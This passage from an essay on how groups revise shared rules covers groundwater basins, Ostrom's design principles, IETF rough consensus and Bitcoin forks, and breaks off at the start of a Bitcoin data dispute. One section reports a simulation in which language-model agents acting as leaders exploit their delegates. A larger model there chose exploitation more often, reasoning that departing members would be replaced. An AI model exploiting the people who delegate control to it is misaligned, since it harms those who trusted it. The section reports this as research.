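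People could adopt the stricter rule one at a time here, without everyone having to agree. That worked because each community had its own project, so people who stayed outside gained nothing from the restraint of those who joined. The lobster fleet doesn't have this advantage, because the three owners who keep fishing through May catch lobsters that the other seven left in the water, whichever club the seven belong to.

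### AI agents that join and leave

In theory, members' ability to move between groups also puts pressure on leaders, because a leader who abuses members may lose them. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) modelled how strong that pressure is and then simulated it with AI agents.

In the model, members of a constituency hand control to one member, called the centre, and share a fixed running cost of 1 per round. Each ordinary member, or delegate, also loses 0.6 a round by giving up control. An agent alone bears the full cost of 1, so joining is worthwhile only if the group has at least three members. The centre can exploit a delegate by taking 0.4 a round for the five rounds before the delegate can leave.

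When a centre loses a delegate, it bears a larger share of the running cost from then on. In a group of seven, its share rises from 1/7 to 1/6, or by about 0.024 a round. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, this future loss is worth about 2.26 today, while exploiting the delegate gains about 1.96, so the centre does better not to exploit. In a group of eight, the loss is worth only about 1.70, and the centre does better to exploit. Large groups therefore cost less to run but give their centres less reason to treat any one member well. For 30 agents all to delegate without being exploited, they need at least five centres.

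The researchers ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Between periods, agents could stay, leave, join another centre or volunteer to lead. Half the simulations began with one centre in charge of everyone and half with all agents independent.

Two or more groups of three to seven members coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, so polycentric arrangements were common, but they never stabilised. Groups grew as large as 14, lost members and formed again. Centres took about 92 percent of the gains from cooperation when the agents began independent and about 104 percent when one centre began in charge, so in the second case delegates as a whole would have been better off alone.

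The departure of members failed to restrain the centres, largely because the centres could replace them. The researchers also gave 1,988 of the centres' decisions to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. It chose new exploitation in 42 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for Luna, and more often mentioned in its explanations that departing members would soon be replaced.

These results are weak evidence about how people behave, because the simulation had no human subjects and all its agents ran on one model. The agents also could not see whether a centre had exploited anyone else, so no centre could get a bad reputation, which is the main sanction in many human groups. Other conditions favoured exit, since exploited delegates always found out and had to leave. Most importantly, the agents could choose a leader but could not change the rules of the game, so the simulation is evidence about whether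 exit can discipline those in charge, but only indirect evidence about whether a group can revise its rules.

### Pumpers in three Los Angeles basins

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes how groundwater users around Los Angeles changed their rules, which required them to give up something valuable. Cities, water companies, factories and farms pumped from the same underground basins, and by the mid-twentieth century they were taking out more water than rain and rivers put back. In basins near the coast, falling water levels let in seawater, which can ruin wells.

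California law made it risky to pump less. Landowners had a right to use the water beneath their land, and others could take any surplus. But someone who openly took non-surplus water for five years could acquire a lasting right to it, which reduced the rights of the others. A city that cut back alone might therefore lose part of its legal claim as well as its water.

In 1937 the city of Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and about thirty other pumpers in the surrounding Raymond Basin. The court asked a state agency to find out how much water the basin could supply each year and how much each party was using. The agency finished its study in 1943. All but one of the pumpers then agreed to cut back in equal proportion, which avoided a fight over whose rights were oldest. In 1944 the judge made the agreement binding on everyone, including the company that had refused, and the California Supreme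 Court upheld the decision in 1949.

The pumpers had worked out the terms themselves. The court gave them an official set of facts, legal protection for anyone who cut back, and power over the one holdout, who could otherwise have pumped the water the others saved.

West Basin, on the coast, was harder. It had hundreds of pumpers, and those closest to the sea had the most to lose. A water company and others sued in 1945, and the next year pumpers set up a private association where they could meet and bargain. State investigators concluded that the basin could safely supply about 30,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres), roughly a third of what people were pumping. The pumpers thought a cut of two-thirds was impossible and negotiated a much smaller one, which they began to follow in 1955.

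Their interim agreement was a conditional commitment that took effect only once the holders of most of the water rights had signed. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign. The final judgment in 1961 bound Hawthorne too, and the city appealed and lost. The judgment allowed users to pump about 64,500 acre-feet a year, more than twice the investigators' figure.

More water therefore had to go into the ground. A private association could not make every beneficiary pay for this, so the pumpers went to the legislature and then to the voters for a special replenishment district. Voters created it in 1959 for West Basin and its inland neighbour, Central Basin. The district could charge for every acre-foot pumped and use the money to buy water to refill the basins. Ostrom, who studied these efforts early in her career, observed that the same people behaved very differently in their monthly association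 meetings, in court and before the legislature.

Central Basin's new district sued in January 1962, most pumpers accepted an interim limit before the end of that year, and the court entered its final judgment in 1965. The first cuts came seven years after the lawsuit in Raymond, ten years after in West Basin and less than one year after in Central Basin. Central Basin's pumpers had watched their neighbours and could copy a legal form that already worked. One advantage of a polycentric system is that one group's long and expensive experiment can save the next group years.

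In all three basins, the court appointed a watermaster to measure everyone's pumping and publish the results. State water officials did this job at first. Pumpers could see how much their neighbours took and go back to court if somebody took too much.

By the measures used for Monhegan, this is strong evidence that users can revise a rule, because they tightened it and changed their behavior. It is much weaker evidence that they can manage without a sovereign. State officials established the facts, state law gave the new district its power to charge, and judges bound the people who refused to agree. But the state did not choose the terms, and the pumpers in West Basin rejected the cut that its investigators recommended.

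Neighboring Orange County, by contrast, never divided up the rights to its main basin. Instead, a district charges people for pumping. The state was involved there too, since the legislature created the district in 1933.

### Basins that did not organise

Most of California did not follow these examples. By 2014, courts had set pumping rights in only about two dozen of the state's more than 500 groundwater basins. Many of the others had no serious overdraft, but some of the most depleted basins, especially in the San Joaquin Valley, had no effective limits on pumping.

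Ostrom recognized that users sometimes fail. Theesfeld, McGinnis and Cole (2024), in *Dangers of Commonism, or Ostrom vs. the Commonizers*, point out that her *Governing the Commons* has a chapter on failed and fragile institutions. One of its cases is the desert part of San Bernardino County, where an agency responsible for a very large area started a lawsuit in the 1960s to divide the water and gave up in the 1970s. The pumpers there had the same courts and state law as those in Los Angeles, but these evidently weren't enough when the pumpers had too little in common.

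In 2014, during a severe drought, California passed the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act. It required local agencies in the more important basins to write plans to end overdraft within about twenty years. A state department reviews each plan. If a plan is inadequate, the State Water Resources Control Board can put the basin on probation, make pumpers report their use and pay fees, and eventually impose its own plan. The act largely exempts basins where a court already limits pumping, including Raymond, West and Central.

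The state has used these powers. In 2023 it found the plans for six San Joaquin Valley basins inadequate, and in 2024 the board put two of them, Tulare Lake and Tule, on probation, the first basins it had placed there. The most depleted basins have until 2040, the law's main deadline, to comply.

The act is hard to reconcile with the idea that users will generally solve overdraft by themselves, since they had many decades to do so. It still lets them try first, but a basin's pumpers now bargain with a form of state backing, because they know that the alternative to their own plan is the state's.

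State control has also failed. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom describes developing countries that nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s and then lacked the money and staff to monitor their use. Local limits lost their legal standing and nothing effective replaced them, so resources that communities had managed became open to anyone.

### Ostrom's design principles

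Ostrom first hoped to find the particular rules that made shared resources last. She and her colleagues read hundreds of case studies and found 27 different kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. No particular rule worked everywhere. She turned instead to broader features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, and called them design principles. In the updated form that she gave in 2010, they are:

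1. Users know who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who monitor the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users have quick and cheap local ways to settle disputes.
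7. The government recognises users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, users organise in several layers, with smaller bodies inside larger ones.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that had tested these principles. By Ostrom's summary, about two-thirds of the studies confirmed that robust systems have most of the principles and failed systems do not. Some of the researchers who disagreed had read the principles very rigidly and thought that successful systems were more flexible. The reviewers also split three of the principles into parts because the originals combined things that can vary separately, such as the boundaries around the users and around the resource.

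Two-thirds is respectable for a theory meant to cover fisheries, forests and irrigation canals on several continents. But the evidence comes mostly from comparing cases, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Users may watch one another closely because the resource is in good condition and worth protecting. The seventh principle also depends on a cooperative government, so the principles don't describe how groups manage without a sovereign.

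The third principle matters most for rule revision, but it requires only that the people affected can take part. It doesn't specify how much agreement they need or what happens to those who lose. Ostrom's own condition for rule change is more specific about agreement, since it requires that enough users expect to gain more from the change than they give up. A system's survival also doesn't show that its users kept control of its rules. Theesfeld and colleagues note that the Spanish irrigation systems Ostrom studied may have begun as informal arrangements among peasants, but that by the early modern period an urban oligarchy controlled irrigation throughout Valencia.

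## Internet standards: changing protocols by rough consensus

The engineers who maintain the internet's protocols revise them all the time, but unlike the groundwater users around Los Angeles, they cannot go to court to make a holdout adopt a new one. A protocol is a shared rule about how machines exchange data, such as which message comes first or how to encrypt the data. Many of the internet's core protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body without formal members. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and people take part as individuals, although many do so on an employer's time.

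David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, told the IETF in 1992, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." He offered "rough consensus and running code" instead.

### From a draft to a standard

Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, set out the procedure, which engineers usually call RFC 2026. RFC stands for Request for Comments, the series in which the IETF publishes its documents. With the working habits that have grown up around it, a change goes through these steps:

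1. Somebody posts an Internet-Draft. Anyone may do this, and the draft expires after about six months unless its authors renew it.
2. The chairs of a working group ask its mailing list whether to adopt the draft. If the group adopts it, the group controls the text from then on, and the original author becomes its editor.
3. When the text seems finished, the chairs issue a working group last call, often for two weeks, and then judge whether there is rough consensus to publish.
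4. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), about fifteen engineers who each oversee an area of work, issues a last call to the whole IETF. It lasts at least two weeks.
5. The steering group ballots. A member who enters a "Discuss" normally holds up the document until someone resolves the problem.
6. The RFC Editor prepares the text and publishes it. Nobody alters an RFC after that, so a later revision needs a new RFC that replaces or updates the old one.
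7. Companies and volunteers build the new protocol into their products, or ignore it.

Anyone who thinks a working group got a decision wrong can appeal to the chairs, then to the area director who supervises them, then to the steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee. The appeal must start within two months of the decision. The first few levels are not very independent of one another, since area directors appoint the chairs and also sit on the steering group. A nominating committee chooses both the steering group and the board. Ten of the nominating committee's members are drawn at random from volunteers who have recently taken part in the IETF.

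This is a rule of change in Hart's sense, and the IETF can use it to change its own procedures. It is drafting a replacement for RFC 2026, and that replacement goes through drafts and last calls like any other document.

The seventh step has no enforcement. The IETF can't fine or expel a company that ignores a new standard, and nobody certifies products. Engineers find out whether a product follows the rules by connecting it to other products, and the usual penalty for getting them wrong is that the connection fails.

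### When one objection is enough

The IETF has never set the share of support needed for rough consensus. *On Consensus* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest explanation of what chairs should look for. It advises them to ask whether the group has dealt with every serious objection, and to pay much less attention to how many people are on each side.

Rough consensus requires a group to address objections, but not to give objectors what they want. Suppose a hundred engineers support a new message format and one objects that it will crash a common type of router. If nobody looks into this, there is no rough consensus, even at a hundred to one. If the group tests the routers and finds that they work, it has answered the objection, and the chairs can go ahead even if the objector still disagrees. The group has also answered the objection if it finds that a few old routers do crash but decides, after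 discussing it, that the benefit is worth the damage.

Working groups sometimes hum for or against a proposal, which gives the chair a rough sense of support without a count. Resnick thought a hum should start a discussion about why people object. He also argued that discussing these reasons protects a group from people who recruit supporters, because an argument gains no weight when fifty newcomers repeat it.

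Rough consensus avoids much of the bargaining problem that Buchanan and Tullock saw in unanimity. An engineer who objects has to give a technical reason, and loses the power to block once the group has answered it. The group's one or two chairs decide what counts as an answer, which gives them a good deal of discretion.

Resnick's account went beyond describing existing practice. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), which criticized an earlier version, said it made "fundamental enhancements" to the IETF's process. The older guidelines for working groups said that the dominant view should generally prevail, that 51 percent agreement was too little for rough consensus, and that 99 percent was more than it required. So the IETF has two ideas of rough consensus that usually give the same result. One concerns how widely people agree, and the other concerns whether anyone has answered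 the objectors.

### TLS 1.3 and the banks

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts most web traffic. Version 1.2 dates from 2008. The working group posted its first draft of version 1.3 in April 2014, revised it 28 times and published it in August 2018.

The change that caused the most trouble was to how a browser and a server agree on a secret key. In one common method under TLS 1.2, the browser chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's long-term public key. Anyone who later obtained the matching private key could decrypt every conversation they had recorded. To prevent this, the working group decided early on to remove the method and require fresh keys for each session in ordinary connections.

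Banks had built monitoring systems that relied on the old weakness. Equipment inside their data centres held copies of their servers' private keys and used them to decrypt traffic and check it for fraud, malware and faults. In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology arm of a trade association for large American financial firms, asked the working group to keep the old method. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson said no and added, "You're a bit late to the party." The working group had removed the method about a dozen drafts earlier.

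Timing mattered because the people who wanted to remove the old method in 2014 needed rough consensus to do it, but by 2016 the banks were the ones who needed consensus, to put it back, and they could not get it. In 2017 some engineers proposed letting a server reuse one key for many sessions and share it with monitoring equipment. Others proposed a version that required the browser's consent. The working group discussed these ideas in Prague in July 2017 and in London in March 2018, but did not reach consensus to take up the work at either meeting.

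Opponents thought nobody could confine such a feature to a bank's own data centre, since a government or an internet provider could demand the same access elsewhere. A 2014 IETF policy also treated mass surveillance as an attack on the internet that protocol design should resist. Network operators could still record session keys at the servers themselves, route traffic through a machine that decrypts it, or stay on TLS 1.2 inside their own networks. Supporters of the request replied that these alternatives were expensive and did not work well at the banks' scale. The objection had merit, and the group mostly answered that the banks should bear the expense.

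The banks could also turn to another standards body. In late 2018 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a variant of TLS 1.3 called eTLS, in which the server keeps reusing a key that monitoring equipment also holds. The IETF objected to the name, and ETSI changed it to Enterprise Transport Security the next year. An ordinary TLS 1.3 browser can connect to such a server and will not normally detect the difference. So although the banks failed to get the shared standard changed, they could still do much of what they wanted on their own servers. Because both kinds of server worked with the same browsers, TLS did not split into rival systems as Bitcoin has.

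### Equipment that nobody had consulted

The working group had a harder problem with existing servers whose operators had raised no objections. When a browser connects, it announces the newest version of TLS it supports, and a server that only knows an older version should reply with that one. Some servers dropped the connection instead. The designers therefore left the old version field permanently set to 1.2 and listed the real versions in a new part of the message, which old servers ignore.

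Another obstacle was middleboxes, the firewalls and filters that inspect traffic between browsers and servers. Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017. Some Blue Coat filtering equipment broke the connections, which cut off users in schools and offices, and Google had to switch it off. Google, Mozilla and Facebook spent much of that year testing variants on live traffic to see which ones got through.

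The solution, in place since the November 2017 draft, was to make the opening messages of a TLS 1.3 connection look like those of a TLS 1.2 connection resuming an earlier session. The browser sends a session identifier that has no purpose, and both sides can send a message that announces a change of encryption but has no effect. Middleboxes recognise the pattern and let the connection pass.

The makers of this equipment had no vote and mostly took no part in the discussion, but the working group still had to design around their machines. The obstacle was equipment whose makers had assumed the rule would never change, rather than people who refuse to go along with a common decision, as Hobbes feared. To try to keep the problem from recurring, Google engineers have since made Chrome include random, meaningless values in its opening messages, so that equipment that can't handle unfamiliar values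 fails at once, while its maker can still fix it.

### IPv6: thirty years to get halfway

The network uses Internet Protocol addresses to determine where to deliver data. Version 4 of the protocol, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and by the early 1990s engineers could see that this would not be enough. The IETF chose a successor, IPv6, in 1994 and published its first specification in December 1995. IPv6 has 128-bit addresses, which provide enough for any foreseeable use.

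The switch to IPv6 has taken three decades, although agreeing on the protocol took only a few years. In June 2012, when large websites and internet providers turned on IPv6 permanently in a coordinated launch, fewer than 1 percent of Google's users connected to it over IPv6. By the end of 2025, close to half did. APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, samples users differently and measured about 40 percent. More than 70 percent of Google's users in France, Germany and India had IPv6, compared with only around a tenth in Spain.

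TLS 1.3 spread far more quickly than IPv6, mainly because early adopters benefit straight away. Facebook reported that TLS 1.3 already protected more than half of the company's internet traffic in the month the standard was published. If 60 percent of servers support TLS 1.3, an upgraded browser gets better encryption on 60 percent of its connections and falls back to the old version on the rest. A network that adopts IPv6 when 60 percent of the internet supports it still needs IPv4 to reach the other 40 percent, because a machine with only one kind of address can't connect directly to a machine with only the other. Until nearly everyone else has moved, the network has to either run both systems or pay for equipment that translates between them.

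Holdouts also found ways to make IPv4 last. Home routers and mobile carriers let many devices share one address, and organisations with spare addresses sell them. The internet kept working after the central stock of unallocated IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. These fixes made sense for each network that used them, but together they removed most of the pressure to switch to IPv6.

Adopting IPv6 is therefore a coordination problem, like the fishing crews' move to a new radio channel, yet it has been slow. Networks that could decide for many users at once tended to adopt it first. Reliance Jio, for example, built its Indian mobile network with IPv6 from the start in 2016, so its customers did not have to make the choice themselves.

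### Browsers and cloud companies

A few companies can decide whether a large part of the web adopts a new protocol. Chrome accounts for around two thirds of browser use, and browsers update automatically. Cloudflare and a handful of similar companies carry traffic between visitors and millions of websites, and can turn on a new protocol for all those sites.

The latest example is the move to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve methods that TLS 1.3 uses to agree on keys, and somebody could record traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. A newer method, ML-KEM, relies instead on a mathematical problem about lattices that researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. A hybrid key exchange runs both methods and combines the results, so an attacker has to break both.

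*Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, specifies three such hybrids. The IETF published it as a proposed standard in August 2026, but most of the switch had already happened by then. Chrome had turned on an early version by default in April 2024. In early 2024, about 2 percent of TLS 1.3 connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption. By December 2026, hybrid ML-KEM protected about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reached the company, according to Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026), a technical blog that cites Cloudflare.

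Cloudflare also connects to the servers that host its customers' websites, and only about 15 percent of those servers used the hybrid method. Thousands of separate owners run them, and each has to update its own. The two figures measure different things, but one would expect such a gap if a few companies control one end of the connection and no one controls all of the other end.

Browser makers can also force a change. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1, both old and weak, in 2020. A website that did not upgrade would stop working for nearly everyone. The IETF formally retired the two versions only in March 2021. Browser makers also made encryption a practical requirement for HTTP/2, a faster way of fetching web pages, although the IETF working group could not agree in 2015 to require it. The main browsers support HTTP/2 only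 over encrypted connections, so in practice public websites that use it have to encrypt it.

This is a form of central power that website owners can't easily escape, but it falls well short of sovereignty. The companies compete with one another, and a browser that breaks too many sites loses users, which is why Google backed down over the Blue Coat filters in 2017. Mozilla briefly restored the old versions of TLS in March 2020 because some government sites with information about COVID-19 still depended on them. The companies also have the most influence when a change requires little work from everyone else. Only about 1 percent of connections still used TLS 1.0 and 1.1 when the companies announced the end of support for them, and nobody has risked trying to retire IPv4 in the same way.

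Governments are also pushing for the change. Kernel-Error reports that the American standards agency NIST will treat quantum-vulnerable methods as outdated after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, and that the European Union wants high-risk uses converted by the end of 2030. Browser makers began switching years before these dates, so the deadlines probably explain little of the 70 percent, though they may matter more for the remaining servers.

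The change will be slower where more parties have to act. A server also has to prove its identity, which involves certificate issuers as well as the browser and the server. The IETF's *Post-Quantum Authentication* describes this part as much further behind and says writing specifications is no longer the only cause of delay.

### The dispute over pure ML-KEM

Almost nobody in the IETF opposed the hybrid. The dispute was over a second document, by Deirdre Connolly, which specifies how to use ML-KEM on its own in TLS.

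The case against using ML-KEM alone is that it is fairly new and might have an undiscovered flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that someone breaks the elliptic-curve method while a recorded message still matters, and a 2 percent chance that someone breaks ML-KEM. If the two are independent, the message has a 1 percent chance of exposure under the hybrid, which combines both methods, and 2 percent under pure ML-KEM. The hybrid's advantage shrinks as quantum computers become more likely, and disappears once they can certainly break the older method. Supporters of the pure version point to its simplicity and to buyers, including parts of the American government, whose rules prescribe ML-KEM alone. The pure version saves very little data, because the older method accounts for only 32 of the 1,216 bytes that a browser sends for the key exchange in the most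 common hybrid.

The chairs asked the TLS working group on 1 April 2025 whether to adopt the draft, and announced two weeks later that it had passed. Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed the elliptic curve used in that hybrid, argued in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) that the chairs had made mistakes in both their procedure and their conclusion. The steering group, the IESG, first responded in October 2025. It found no failure of process by the area directors and declined to rule directly on whether the working group had reached consensus. Bernstein appealed again, and the IESG issued a second response at the end of that month. An area director then considered the question of consensus and agreed with the chairs, in an evaluation sent to the IETF's participants (2025) more than six months after the chairs' announcement.

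Adoption only meant that the group would work on the draft. The first last call on publishing it ended in November 2025, and in December a chair told the IETF's TLS mailing list (2025) that there was no consensus to publish it as it stood. A second call did not settle the matter. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Andrew Lee (2026), an opponent of the draft, urged people to join the third call. Lee put the count in the second at 22 to 21 against publication, and complained that an employee of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had appeared on the list for the first time to support the draft.

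The third call ran from 24 June to 8 July 2026. On 19 July one of the chairs, Joseph Salowey, declared rough consensus to publish. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, gives the details in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026). More people supported publication than opposed it, but Salowey wrote that raw numbers did not decide the matter. Among existing participants and people with proven expertise, the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10". A European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses. Salowey answered that the emails were public, that rough consensus had no particular threshold, and that the chairs would release no further analysis.

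Setting aside newcomers is reasonable when one side has advertised for support. Giving a fraction and then refusing to explain it is harder to defend. Resnick's test is whether the group had answered the objections, and nobody can tell that from seven out of ten. One critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, accepted that a revised draft had resolved his technical points. The cryptographer Tanja Lange wrote two days before the call closed that the group had addressed none of hers. Ivezic thinks the decision itself was defensible but faults the chairs for not recording why they considered each main objection answered. That seems right, since under rough consensus an outvoted participant has little protection except the chair's reasons.

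The appeals did not provide much more. Bernstein also took complaints to the Internet Architecture Board, which answered one in January 2026 and denied another on 30 June. Both sides then argued about what the board's answer meant, and the board had to send a clarification. Wouters (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, attributes this to misleading quotation.

The dispute was bitter even though the document compels nobody to do anything. Pure ML-KEM already had its code numbers in the public registry, and some software already supported it. Dukhovni (2026) argued in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that publication merely gives people who choose the method a stable description of how to use it. Lange worried that buyers will take any RFC as the IETF's endorsement. If she is right, the IETF's real power lies in its reputation, and it makes sense to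 fight over what carries its name even when anyone is free to ignore the text.

The hybrid's supporters did better in the registry column that shows whether the IETF recommends a method. The steering group approved the hybrid document in February 2026. The working group later decided to recommend the hybrid's most widely used version, which meant changing its entry in that column from N to Y. According to the IETF's record for *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* (2026), the steering group took the document back from the editors, held a second last call on that change alone, and approved it on 18 June with one "Yes" and thirteen "No Objection" positions. These steps took a little over three weeks.

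Pure ML-KEM is still marked N, meaning the IETF takes no position on whether it is suitable. The draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), went to an IETF-wide last call on 30 July, and the steering group has since approved it. Version 11, dated 17 September, is in the RFC Editor's queue for publication as an informational document, which is not an internet standard.

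## Bitcoin: changing rules when dissenters can split off

The banks that disliked TLS 1.3 could run their own variant and still exchange data with everybody's browsers. That kind of compromise is rarely possible in Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central operator. Its users keep copies of one shared ledger and must agree exactly on which entries are valid. If some of them apply a different rule, the ledger can split in two, creating two currencies.

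### Who has to move

New payments enter the ledger in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes. Changing a rule about blocks involves five groups:

1. Developers write the new software. Most nodes run a program called Bitcoin Core, but anyone can copy its code, change it and publish a rival version.
2. Miners use computing power, or hash power, to compete for the right to add the next block, which earns them new bitcoins and fees. Most of them join pools, whose operators usually choose what goes into a block.
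3. Node operators run software that checks every block and ignores any that breaks its rules.
4. Exchanges and payment companies choose which ledger's coins to trade under the name bitcoin.
5. Holders affect what the coins are worth by buying or selling them.

Checking and punishment are largely automatic. Nodes reject any block that breaks the rules they enforce, so the miner who produced it earns nothing for the electricity used.

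A soft fork tightens a rule, so old software still accepts blocks made under the new rule. A hard fork loosens or replaces a rule, so old software rejects some of the new blocks. If the limit on a block's size is one megabyte, cutting it to half a megabyte is a soft fork and raising it to two is a hard fork.

Soft and hard forks have very different effects on people who do nothing. Nodes follow whichever valid chain has the most computing work behind it. If most hash power enforces a soft fork's tighter rule, old nodes follow that chain, even though their operators never agreed to the change. After a hard fork, anyone who doesn't install the new software stays on the old ledger. *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery* (Foytik, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) explains that soft forks can also split the ledger. If too few miners enforce the tighter rule, the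 nodes that enforce it end up on a separate chain.

### The block size dispute, 2015 to 2017

By 2015 blocks were filling up. One side wanted larger blocks, so that more payments would fit and fees would stay low. The other side feared that larger blocks would make a node too expensive for ordinary people to run, leaving companies to check transactions.

Developers publish proposed changes as numbered Bitcoin Improvement Proposals, or BIPs. Miners usually show that they are ready for a change by setting a marker in their blocks, which is called signalling. These were the main proposals:

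| Proposal | Date | Change | Support required |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIP 101 (Bitcoin XT) | June 2015 | Hard fork to 8 MB, doubling every two years until 2036 | 750 of 1,000 blocks |
| BIP 141 (SegWit) | December 2015 | Soft fork that makes room for more payments | 1,916 of 2,016 blocks |
| BIP 109 (Bitcoin Classic) | January 2016 | Hard fork to 2 MB | 750 of 1,000 blocks |
| BIP 148 | March 2017 | Nodes reject blocks that do not signal for SegWit | None; starts on 1 August 2017 |
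| BIP 91 | May 2017 | Miners reject blocks that do not signal for SegWit | 269 of 336 blocks |
| SegWit2x | May 2017 | SegWit, then a hard fork to 2 MB | 80 percent for SegWit; no further signal for the hard fork |

Bitcoin XT and Bitcoin Classic were rival versions of the software. Eight businesses announced in 2015 that they would support XT, according to Brave New Coin's *Segwit2x, ‘The New York Agreement’*, but neither version came close to the 75 percent of blocks it needed. In February 2016 some miners and Core developers met in Hong Kong and agreed on SegWit first, then a hard fork to about 2 MB. They would adopt the hard fork only "with broad support across the entire Bitcoin community", as Gord reported in Bitcoin Magazine, and it never had that support.

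SegWit, short for Segregated Witness, was the Core developers' own answer. It moved signatures into a separate part of the block that old nodes do not receive, so a block could hold more payments while the part old nodes received stayed within one megabyte. It was a soft fork because old nodes still accepted SegWit payments, treating them as money that anyone could spend, while new nodes required a valid signature.

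Bitcoin's developers set the threshold for activating SegWit at 95 percent miner support to make a split unlikely, but this gave miners with little more than 5 percent of hash power a veto. Miners could signal support from 15 November 2016. LearnBitcoin's *BIP 148 (UASF)* reports that only about 30 percent of blocks signalled support in May and early June 2017.

Some users tried to take the decision away from the miners. In *BIP 148*, Fry (2017) proposed that from 1 August nodes should reject every block that did not signal for SegWit. Miners who ignored this would earn coins that some users refused to accept, and they could lose those coins entirely. Nodes without the new rule would accept both kinds of block, so if the users' chain overtook the other one, those nodes would switch to it and the rewards on the abandoned chain would vanish. The users were taking a risk too, since their chain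 might have hardly any miners.

By early June, 33 companies had backed BIP 148, but Cryptonewz (2017) noted that Coinbase, Blockchain and Kraken, three of the biggest, had not. In *BIP 148 support* (2017), someone asked Bitcoin Core to include the proposal, and one Core developer objected that "There clearly is not widespread consensus for BIP 148."

Meanwhile, 58 companies had agreed at a conference in New York on 23 May to activate SegWit at an 80 percent threshold and carry out a 2 MB hard fork within six months. Zander (2017) quoted the terms on the developers' mailing list. The signatories claimed to represent 83 percent of hash power and 20.5 million wallets, but no Core developers signed (LearnBitcoin, *New York Agreement (NYA)*).

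The software already in use still required 95 percent of blocks to signal for SegWit. BIP 91 offered a way around that threshold. Once 80 percent of blocks carried a second signal, miners would start rejecting any block that did not signal for SegWit. A holdout with 5 percent of hash power would have lost about seven blocks a day, or 90 bitcoins at the reward of the time. BIP 91 took effect on 23 July, the remaining miners began signalling for SegWit, and SegWit became active on 24 August, twenty months after Core developers had proposed it. A large majority of miners had forced the rest to consent without the backing of any law or court.

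Supporters of BIP 148 often say that their deadline made the miners act, as Cryptonewz (2017) reported that August. The deadline can't have been the only cause, because most miners had already promised in New York to activate SegWit. But that deal set no date for SegWit, and after eight months of delay the miners acted nine days before the users' deadline. The deadline probably affected at least the timing.

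Some supporters of large blocks left. Fortune (2017) described a faction led by Amaury Sechet, a former Facebook engineer, who thought that even SegWit2x did too little. On 1 August they started Bitcoin Cash, with 8 MB blocks and no SegWit. Anyone who held bitcoins at the split received the same number of coins on the new ledger. Foytik and colleagues estimate that the new chain began with roughly 5 to 10 percent of hash power.

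The 2 MB hard fork was due in mid-November. Core developers still opposed it, several signatories had withdrawn, and futures traders valued the planned coins at far less than existing bitcoins. On 8 November, less than six months after the signing, the organisers called it off because they had not built enough consensus (FullyCrypto, *What Was the Bitcoin New York Agreement?*). The same companies, claiming the same hash power, had delivered a soft fork, which needed little more than a large majority of miners, but failed to deliver a hard fork, which needed nearly everyone to install new software.

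### Taproot

The next major upgrade, Taproot, made complicated payments cheaper and more private. Developers published the formal proposals in January 2020, and hardly anyone opposed them, but there was disagreement over the decision rule for activating them. Some wanted nodes to enforce the change eventually even if miners never signalled support, as in BIP 148, and others thought this would risk another split.

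Bitcoin adopted the Taproot upgrade through a short trial in 2021. Miners had about three months to signal support in 90 percent of the blocks in a single period (1,815 of 2,016), or the attempt would lapse. They reached that threshold on 12 June, and Taproot became active on 14 November, at block 709,632, which left five months for people to upgrade. Kumar (2026), in *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?*, found that six of nine pools were mining Taproot payments from the first day.

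Taproot took 22 months by the measure used for Monhegan, slightly longer than SegWit, so organised opposition is not the only thing that slows changes to Bitcoin. *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* (2026) still describes Taproot as the most recent major upgrade.

### The data dispute, 2025 and 2026

From late 2022, people used Taproot to store images and other files in the ledger, an unintended use that some users wanted to stop.

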